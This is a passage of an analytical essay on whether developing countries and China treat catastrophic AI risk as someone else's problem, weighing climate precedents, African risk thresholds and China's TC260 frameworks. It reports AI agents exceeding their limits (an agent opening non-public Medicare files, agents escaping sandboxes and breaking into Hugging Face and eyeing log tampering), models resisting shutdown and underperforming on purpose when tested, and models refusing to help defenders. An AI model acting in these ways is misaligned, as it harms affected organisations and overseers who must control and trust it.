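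All three of these people care about the wider debate. The practitioner wants Nigerian policymakers to learn about misuse and failures of oversight, Waslekar wants more awareness of long-term risks, and the attorney says it is dangerous for countries to wait until they feel ready.

People who complain about foreign safety rules usually object to who writes them, as the Pakistani delegate did in Geneva. Waslekar expects most of the Global South to end up as "rule takers". Brazil's request for regulatory freedom is closer to a worry about lost growth.

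Some rules would slow development more than others. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act place duties on the companies that develop frontier models, so almost nobody in a country without such a company has to comply. The country could still be affected if a developer delayed a release or withheld a product. A few weeks of testing before release would do Nairobi little harm, but a ban on powerful open-weight models would do much more.

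### Three meanings of "someone else's problem"

An official who calls catastrophic risk someone else's problem may believe that the risk is not real, that it is real but others must fix it, or that it is real but their own country has no means to act. Each of these beliefs can lead an official to stay silent at a summit, so silence is poor evidence of which one they hold.

The argument supports only the belief that others must deal with the risk. If the risk were unreal, there would be nothing to prevent, so a government that dismisses the danger as a Western fantasy cannot also ask Western countries to pay for preventing it. It also doesn't follow from the premises that a country is powerless, since a country can build no frontier AI, have other priorities and still be able to do something useful.

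Governments can now judge whether the risk is real using an assessment that did not come from the labs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before the Geneva dialogue. The UN set up the panel, whose 40 members come from every region and serve independently of governments and companies. The panel's central warning is that present safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's abilities. It also points out that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

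Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a statement by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel. He pointed to growing evidence that AI systems deceive people, and said that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

He claims that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, which is much weaker than claiming that one is likely. This is a fair answer to an official who thinks the danger is imaginary, but a finance minister can't use it to decide how much to spend, because it doesn't include a probability. The panel also takes other risks seriously. NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI* lists findings about harm to users' mental health, sexual deepfakes, and translation errors that can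 affect medical diagnoses. Researchers in Kenya and California could both find their main concerns in the panel's report.

The panel offers some support for the belief that countries lack the means to act. Most countries, including advanced economies, do not have the expertise to assess the most capable new models. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) adds that developing countries often depend on technologies they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt.

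Abungu and colleagues explain why national rules may not help much. If a government blocks an AI service, people can still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides where they are. The government may also struggle to limit the computing behind the service, because the data centres may be in another country. At the end of 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They attribute this to a shortage of money and experts and to "endless" other priorities.

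A shortage of money explains only part of it. Ireri and colleagues estimate that refurbished hardware for running the largest open-weight models costs between $40,000 and $300,000 or more. A university department in Nairobi may be unable to afford that, but a national government could if it wanted to. People with the skills to use the hardware are probably harder to get, since many leave for jobs abroad. So when governments say they have no means, for many of them this partly reflects their priorities.

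### The comparison with climate change

Climate diplomacy has a principle for dangers that all countries share but only some have caused. The UN climate convention of 1992 calls it "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every country has a duty to protect the climate, but the duties differ according to how much each has contributed to the problem and what means it has to deal with it. The convention lists the industrialised countries and asks them to lead in cutting emissions, and it requires the richer ones to help pay developing countries' costs.

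Much of this applies to AI. The danger is shared because software and its effects cross borders. Countries contribute to it very unequally, since the United States and China have most of the computing power. Countries also have unequal means of dealing with it. Those with both labs and testers could pay for tests in other countries' languages and clinics, much as rich countries help pay for flood defences they will never use.

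When the climate convention was drafted in 1992, most climate damage still lay in the future. The convention states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions. The UN panel's warning about evidence that arrives too late follows the same reasoning. This precedent weakens the objection that AI is different because climate damage is measurable and already happening, while an AI catastrophe lies in the future and experts dispute whether it will come at all.

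Measurement is a bigger obstacle than uncertainty. Climate negotiators could count tonnes of carbon dioxide, trace them to countries and estimate the warming they would cause, but AI risk has no comparable unit. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but some Chinese companies get good results with less of it, and a careless small developer could be more dangerous than a careful large one. The panel calls evaluation methods "underdeveloped", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Without a unit, governments cannot work out what each country owes or when it has met its obligation.

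The dispute over probability makes this worse. A government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely will offer very little, and there is no agreed estimate to prove it wrong. The money has to come before any harm occurs, because no company could compensate a country for thousands of deaths, let alone for extinction. Rich countries have resisted paying after the fact even for climate damage. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they recorded that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

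The convention's lists would also fit AI badly. They sort countries roughly by their wealth in 1992, when China counted as a developing country. An AI treaty that copied them would oblige Portugal, which has no frontier lab, to help pay for prevention, but would exempt China, which has the second-largest AI industry. A fairer rule would place the duty on countries whose companies train frontier models, or on the companies themselves.

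Developing countries would also have less bargaining power over AI than they have over climate. Rich countries need them in climate agreements because their emissions are large and in many cases rising, but a country that trains no frontier models has no training runs to give up in exchange for money.

Developers also cannot bear the whole burden of delay themselves. An AI company can pay for its own tests and safeguards, but if it holds back a model that would have helped nurses in Rwanda, some of the burden of prevention falls on Rwandans. The premise that developers should bear this burden is therefore in tension with the premise that safety must not slow development. A government that wants both needs developers to spend more on safety without taking longer over it, which may be possible for some precautions but surely not for all.

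### Harm that crosses borders

The usual reply to "not our problem" is that the harm will spread beyond where developers built the model. Abungu and colleagues make this argument most fully. They write about "highly capable AI", meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which in 2024 they expected within five to ten years. They describe six ways such systems could hurt the Global South, five of which depend on conditions that are more common there.

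The economic risk is close to what Nigerian officials already fear. Companies in rich countries send telemarketing and computing work abroad because labour is cheaper there. If AI can do the work, they may automate it and bring it home, and the countries that now do it would lose export income. Robots could later allow companies to bring manufacturing home too, and many poor countries have hoped to grow through manufacturing.

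Sceptics say that armed groups in poor countries lack the knowledge and computers to use advanced AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign backers can supply them. They cite Sudan, where critics have accused Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of sending drones and other weapons to the warring sides. Prices may also fall, as they did for drones.

AI could also make repression last longer. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse or turn on the dictator who gave the order, while a machine under his control has no conscience that could make it disobey. In many countries, the courts and civil society groups that might stop him are weak or short of money.

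Their argument about manipulation has weaker support. They argue that AI systems could more easily mislead people in developing countries, who trust AI more and on average have less schooling. The link to schooling rests on research into belief in false scientific claims, and they say only that the same "could largely be true" of manipulation. The remaining local risk they describe is that AI trained mostly on Western data and by Western standards may entrench Western cultural norms.

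The sixth risk is that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and causes mass death. This risk has little to do with whether a country is rich or poor, and the authors say that at worst it could cause human extinction.

The CIGI paper relies on forecasts and other people's research, and it gives no probabilities. It is most useful for countering the premise that the urgent harms in developing countries are different from the catastrophic risks of AI. Lost jobs, civil war and repression are already urgent in many of these countries, and more capable AI could worsen all of them. A health ministry may still have better uses for its money this year than preparing for a loss of control over AI, but the two sets of concerns are harder to separate than the premise suggests.

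Developing countries must take the risk seriously because the harm crosses borders, but this does not mean they owe the cost of preventing it. A village downstream of a neighbour's unsafe dam has good reason to build flood defences and also a fair claim against the neighbour. Likewise, the spread of harm across borders arguably strengthens developing countries' claim on the countries that profit.

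### How large a loss counts as severe

The usual definitions of catastrophe can exclude losses that would ruin a small country. According to Ireri and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's yearly output, and Britain could largely cover it from insurance, reserves and borrowing. For Kenya, the same loss would be about 150% of yearly output and 20 times the country's foreign reserves.

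Ireri and colleagues therefore propose a different threshold for Africa: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or an economic loss equal to 5% of a country's GDP. Hundreds of deaths or grave injuries would also meet the threshold if they occurred within weeks. For Kenya, 5% of GDP is roughly $6.5 billion, about a thirtieth of the $200 billion in their example. For São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa, it is about $40 million.

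A relative threshold makes sense for deciding which losses a country can recover from. It may include too much at the bottom of the scale, since a bad failure at a single bank or port could cost $40 million. At the top it excludes some serious events, such as the ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which cost about 2.4% of GDP and would not qualify even if frontier AI had made it possible. Ireri and colleagues accept that the exact figure is open to debate.

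For a risk to count as severe in the framework, the harm must be both large and sudden, so a thousand deaths spread over ten years would not count. It must also pass a "but-for" test borrowed from law, which requires that the loss would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. This high bar is meant to help evaluators with little money concentrate on cases where AI makes the difference.

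To explain how such a loss comes about, they split risk into hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (a weakness that lets the hazard do damage) and exposure (where the two meet). The only case they work through fully is the global campaign to eradicate malaria, which the World Health Organization led from 1955. The hazard was the same disease everywhere. In much of Africa, the vulnerability was weak health services, which had to treat existing patients while money went to eradication. The exposure was the vast area where malaria was present. Planners used much the same strategy across the world, and it succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa.

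Ireri and colleagues only sketch how AI would fit this model, but one of their examples, incitement in a conflict zone, can be worked out in more detail. The hazard is a person who uses a frontier model to produce large amounts of propaganda suited to local ethnic or political divisions. The vulnerability includes weak policing, few fact-checkers and models whose safeguards work badly in the local language. The Rwandan attorney points out that during the 1994 genocide, the Kinyarwanda word *gukora*, "to work", was also a euphemism for killing. A safeguard designed to detect open calls to violence could miss messages that use the word this way. Exposure extends beyond internet users because people can repeat the messages on the radio, by text or in person.

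Such a campaign could contribute to hundreds of deaths within weeks and so cross the threshold. The but-for test is much harder to pass, because the organisers of the 1994 genocide incited people over the radio without any AI. An evaluator would have to show that the model raised the death toll above what people would have caused with a radio station alone. Ireri and colleagues give no case of this, so for now the possibility is a reason to test models in more languages but not evidence of a known danger.

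Dividing risk into parts such as hazard and vulnerability helps with the question of who should pay, because different people control each part. A lab can reduce the hazard by training its AI model to refuse harmful requests, and only the lab can do this if the model is closed. Police, broadcasters and local fact-checkers can reduce the vulnerability, but a lab in California has little power over them. The claim that developers should pay is most convincing for the hazard. For the rest, an African government could fairly ask for money, as it does for climate defences, but it would have to do much of the work itself.

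Ireri and colleagues find no specifically African danger in loss of control. Developers everywhere use the same training methods and kinds of model, so a system that learns to exploit a badly chosen goal will do so in Lagos as well as in London. Such a fault may show up sooner in Africa, where conditions differ more from those in training. A tester who finds one in Lagos would also protect people in London, so rich countries have a self-interested reason to pay for the work.

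Abungu was a lead author of both the CIGI paper and this framework, and each has several authors who work with the ILINA Program in Kenya, so the two are not independent evidence. They show that some African researchers reject the conclusion that catastrophic risk is someone else's problem, but not how many do.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, opened non-public files on an Australian government website. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on emails and messages the government released in November, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. No outside attacker was involved, and OpenAI said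 its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
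| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, inform the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches the Australian public | 97 |

The damage was small, far below any threshold for catastrophe. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the incident to 18 June and reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The case still shows what a country without a frontier lab can find out and do when somebody else's AI causes harm on its territory.

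Australia did not detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have gone unnoticed if the company had not reported it. OpenAI caused most of the delay by waiting about four weeks after recording the incident before it told anyone in Australia. The government then took nine days to pass the news from an inbox for public tip-offs to the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for telling Australia late, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

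Once Australia knew about the incident, it could do quite a lot. Officials closed the portal, checked their own logs and opened a forensic investigation. The government complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI's Kwon flew from the United States to answer parliament's questions. But OpenAI held most of the evidence about what its agents had done elsewhere, and no affected government could have searched it for itself. The company was using around 7,000 processors and spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records, and it had notified over 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

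Australia had few legal means to respond. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell a government about such breaches. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's copy of another outlet's report, the agent had broken no existing law. The same report says that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which would leave the legal question untested.

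On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He plans a bill in 2027 and a regulator that can fine companies and evaluate their models. He said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, though the softer wording in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is that the government should "consider" it.

Australia is also a rich American ally with a strong intelligence agency and its own AI safety institute. A poorer country would depend on the same email from the company, with fewer people to check its claims. It might also find it harder to bring a senior executive before its parliament. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, because other people could use agents to break in deliberately. The advice is sensible, and following it would make the targeted countries pay for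 part of the prevention, whoever built the agent.

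## China's view of catastrophic risk

China builds advanced AI systems itself, and its best models trail the American ones by months. Its diplomats and scientists have warned of AI beyond human control since at least 2023. Even so, two arguments against treating the risk as China's own problem are often heard there. One is that the gravest dangers appear only at a level of ability that Chinese models have not reached, so for now only the American labs pose them. The other is that American warnings and calls to slow down serve to hold China back.

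Both arguments appeared in public debate in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for a more moderate pace of frontier AI development, and Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington.

### Eric Xu's remark

Eric Xu is the rotating chairman of Huawei, China's main supplier of hardware for training AI. He told reporters at the company's annual conference in Shanghai that American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too, though he also wanted a balance between development and managing risk. His remarks appear in *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report published by The Standard.

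Xu often qualified his remarks with "maybe". He was talking about what developers can observe, and did not claim that the risks are America's responsibility to solve. He has a point, because nobody outside the American labs knows what their unreleased models can do. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that an Oxford researcher agrees with Xu's premise.

Xu's advice to speed up is harder to defend. If AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, a company below that level has time to prepare, and speeding up would shorten that time. Xu could reply that nobody can study a danger before it appears. Safety researchers in San Francisco give a similar reason for working with the most capable models. Huawei would also gain from faster development because developers would need more of its hardware, although Xu admitted that it already cannot make enough to meet Chinese demand.

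Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, describes a report by a Chinese think tank with ties to the state. The think tank's researchers accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but they made this a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. That is a forecast about the technology, which an official in Washington could also make.

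### What the foreign ministry said

On 14 September 2026, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) presents this as an accusation against Washington, though he names no country in that sentence.

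A day after his first statement, Guo was asked about the American warnings and said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) also quotes him saying that no single country or enterprise can find effective solutions alone. Headlines that used only the first statement made the ministry sound more dismissive than it was.

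State newspapers were harsher. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a Global Times editorial that called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". China Daily described the three American companies' plan as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, by Hall, Pan and Baptista for Reuters, reports that Chinese researchers made the same complaint.

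If American labs slowed down alone, China would benefit because its own labs could catch up. A slowdown would hold China back only if Chinese companies had to join it, or if the United States used the time to tighten its chip controls. The Global Times editorial referred to these constraints as "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". China's fear of them is reasonable after four years of American export controls. But that fear concerns the motives of the people giving the warning, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

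In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy, argues that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, classes export controls as a risk to AI safety. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists them alongside flaws in chips and software, because "individual countries" use them to cut off supplies that AI developers need. Under this framework, even American controls meant to make AI safer by slowing Chinese development count as a safety risk.

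### Loss of control in three frameworks

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on the same day Guo spoke of fearmongering. It has published a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. Each version lists risks, with technical and administrative measures against them. None is binding, but a Chinese law professor, Wen Yuheng, told state television that regulators can use the latest one as a ruler for measuring companies. His interview, in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), also explains how the three versions differ.

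The most detailed outside study of the second version is *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The table lists the passages on loss of control beside the other main changes.

| Version | Loss of control | Other main concerns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | Flaws in the technology and dangers in its use | CNA, CCTV News |
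| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; people must keep the final decision, with emergency switches for extreme cases | Weapons, open-weight models, jobs | CNA, Sheehan and Singer |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown, deceived testers and broken into real systems; AI has begun to speed up its own progress | Agents and robots | TC260, CCTV News |

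The 2024 framework discussed a risk that it could not rule out, while Framework 3.0, two years later, describes reported incidents. A box in Framework 3.0 recounts reports of models that altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of isolation and into outside systems to raise their test scores. It credits "industry reports" and names no company or country. Framework 3.0 classifies this behaviour as a risk inherent in AI models, which would include Chinese ones.

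The drafters go further in the preface, writing that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency because models have begun to improve themselves. They say people need to watch whether AI's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control, but they make no prediction.

Version 2.0 had already warned that extremists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also treats loss of control as something for Chinese developers to guard against. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who thought the document had brought existential risks into policy. A year before Xu's remark, the drafters thanked his company, Huawei, among others, for helping with the document.

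Framework 3.0 also has the backing of China's leader. One of its five principles calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI stays under human control. Xi used almost the same words in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes at length. The match shows that China's top leadership now approves of language about preventing loss of control. It doesn't prove that TC260 has new powers, because Chinese officials routinely repeat their leader's phrases.

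Catastrophic risks appear in the catalogue, but they are not necessarily a high priority. Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks, and Sheehan and Singer note that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. The third version still makes innovation the "first priority" in its opening principles. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, points out that the third version also covers threats to official ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. The commentary contrasts this with debate in the US Congress, which focuses on how powerful a model is.

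The Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* used stronger words in November 2026, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

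### Scientists and testers

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have gone further than the official documents in warning about AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said in 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and he called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. That year he also signed the open letter asking labs to pause giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

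These statements come from the memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. They are real public statements by prominent people, but they don't show how common such views are among Chinese scientists.

Yao and Zeng are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with Xue Lan, a leading adviser on AI policy. The association existed by June 2025, and MIRI calls it China's AI safety institute. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, the country's largest AI event, held each year in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological,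 radiological or nuclear weapons. The word "development" in the association's name fits the official view that safety must not hold back growth.

Concordia AI, which follows this field most closely, published *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* in July. It also runs its own tests through a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, and reports the results in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. For the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen several times over, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

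Concordia reported those trends for frontier models in general, so they do not show how Chinese models compare with American ones. But researchers with a base in Beijing are using the platform to measure the danger that Xu thought Chinese developers could not yet perceive. They presented the platform's second version at the Shanghai conference that Xi opened.

Chinese companies have also taken some precautions. In autumn 2026, Concordia's newsletter covered Z.ai's (also known as Zhipu) staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Kimi models for cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Z.ai presumably released its model in stages because it thought the model might do harm.

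### Are Chinese models too weak to be dangerous?

Several kinds of behaviour described in American warnings have already appeared in China. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, cautions that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column in the Korea Times by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke, cites the paper and adds that some Chinese agents have shown deceptive tendencies like those of American ones.

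The clearest case is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August 2026 it got around the limits of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing models safely. CNA writes that the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke credits the finding to Frontier Security, an American firm. The two accounts probably describe the same test.

State researchers had found problems a year earlier. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, tested 15 models from three Chinese companies, including two from DeepSeek. Its tests of Chinese models have identified high risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the academy hides most of the names when it reports results. Chinese regulators may therefore know much more about these risks than users do.

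None of these reports describes an attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face in July 2026. Xu's claim could still be true in a weaker sense, if the most serious forms of the behaviour require more capable models than China has. But the lag is short, and if the best Chinese models are about four months behind, Chinese developers could soon face what their American rivals faced that summer. Thorbecke reaches the same conclusion from how much Chinese companies are investing in agents.

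Self-improving AI could shorten the wait. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on it, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms. Chinese lab leaders now discuss it openly, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. His impression is that the companies expect AI to match human abilities but give less thought to AI that far exceeds them, which may explain why they pursue self-improvement without much alarm.

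Another possible reason Chinese developers might not feel the risks is that they may test for them less. Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. The shortage of advanced chips makes it harder to catch up, because safety evaluations need chips too. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* includes chips for safety evaluations in its definition of compute scarcity. If too little testing is the cause, testing current models more would help, and building more powerful ones would make the problem worse.

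### Three readings of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on a test of how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were impossible as set. Without being told to, the agents escaped their sandboxes, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the largest online library of open AI models. According to investigators from the research organisation METR, at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions.

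Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to go through the logs. Leading American models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines.

People in China drew different lessons from this. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found that state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model". In this reading, the affair showed American recklessness, and a Chinese model came to the rescue.

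In July, Global Times published an article arguing for open models. Chen Jing, of a technology research institute, told the newspaper that the closed American approach had structural flaws because filters against misuse also block people trying to stop an attack. Others quoted in the article argued that openness and cooperation deal with global risks better than barriers do. Washington was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models at the time, so the argument was useful to Chinese companies as well as to network defenders.

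The story of the rescue is poorly supported. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said that the company contained the attack quickly with the help of GLM-5.2. But the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both the OpenAI report and the independent one closely, found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used the model mostly to investigate afterwards. Chen's narrower complaint is still valid, because the American models did refuse to help the victim.

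Global Times did not mention that the freedom open models gave Hugging Face to analyse an attack would also let a criminal plan one. TC260's Framework 3.0 is more even-handed. It says that outsiders cannot properly audit the safeguards of closed models, but that users of open models can remove the safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy once a model is public.

In the third reading, the break-in is a warning to everyone, China included. *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, covered the incident prominently on 29 August. In a neutral, technical report, the newspaper asked how to stop groups of agents from amplifying risk together. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, advised organisations to treat every agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the security company Qihoo 360, worried about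 agents' persistence. He wrote that a human hacker gets tired after several hundred failures, whereas an agent can fail 10,000 times and succeed on the next attempt.

State media were therefore divided. The patriotic readings came from outlets and accounts that address a general public at home or abroad, and ChinaTalk suspects that some were commercially motivated, since nationalism sells. The more worried readings came from people who would have to defend Chinese networks. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an article of 13 September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. In what seems to be the same article, he also warned that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control.

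### A leading developer that speaks as a developing country

China's foreign policy on AI is based on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which its government issued in October 2023. The government used the initiative to support talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and a stronger voice for developing countries. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier models. Few countries build such models and many want a say in the rules, and China was presenting itself as belonging to both groups.

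Both descriptions are partly true. China is a developing country by the UN's definition, and American controls keep it from buying the best chips, much as prices keep others from doing so. Some passages in its safety documents seem written with other developing countries in mind. OhmyNews reports that an appendix to Framework 3.0 lists respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides among the principles of trustworthy AI. Those principles would appeal to a government in Africa or Southeast Asia that wants to use both American and Chinese models.

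China is also a source of the risk, though, because it is a leading AI developer. Developing countries' arguments about others' responsibility would apply to China more than to any country except the United States. China's officials tend to avoid this difficulty by speaking of shared duties. Guo, for example, said that no single country can solve the problem alone, which puts no special obligation on the countries whose companies train frontier models.

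At the World AI Conference in July 2025, China proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Concordia AI found the details and timetable vague at the time. The organisation was among the topics the Asia Society reported on from the 2026 conference. In Framework 3.0, that September, TC260 called for full use of "authoritative, open platforms" and gave the organisation as its example.

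Chinese officials now write about the organisation as a working body rather than a proposal. That wording is weak evidence of its standing, because it does not show which governments have joined or whether the organisation has staff, money or any authority over developers. If it turns out to be mainly a way to share training and technology, it would suit the many governments that put capacity-building first in the UN's consultation, but it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

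Chinese diplomats presented another proposal at the UN meetings of September 2025, which Sheehan and Singer describe as a relatively vague call for countries to follow China's way of spreading AI through the economy. China has thus offered other developing countries more concrete help with adopting AI than with catastrophic risk.

### Who the safety documents are for

Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of TC260's framework was written mainly for a domestic audience. The audience matters because a framework written mainly for foreigners would be a form of diplomacy, and its warnings might tell us little about what Chinese regulators will do. The regulator launched version 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. The first version had also led to new Chinese standards. There was some evidence for a foreign audience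 too. The drafters linked the project to the Global AI Governance Initiative and issued an official English translation, and Hong told China Daily that it would align China with international norms and offer a "China solution".

Version 3.0 fits the same pattern. TC260 presented it at the opening of the 2026 Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Thorbecke thinks the English text was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". The timing, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, gives her view some support, and so does the fact that Guo cited the framework to reporters the next day. But the two earlier versions also came out in English, so a translation alone doesn't show a new purpose.

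The contents look more like instructions for users such as a Chinese bank's IT department than diplomacy for foreign ministers. According to an appendix on managing agents, organisations should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve its riskiest actions, and withdraw its credentials when it goes out of use.

Bureaucratic politics is another possible explanation. The Cyberspace Administration did not hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the agency uses the yearly updates to the framework to keep its influence. If so, the updates would be aimed at a domestic audience and would not show that anyone fears a catastrophe.

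The regulator's actions between updates are better evidence. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. The same month it released guidelines for classifying and responding to AI emergencies. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a revision of the cybersecurity law from that period created no new duties for AI developers. In May 2026 three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and told developers to get better at blocking and reversing improper behaviour. Officials are now drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* adds that a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was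 speeding up its research into a broader AI law.

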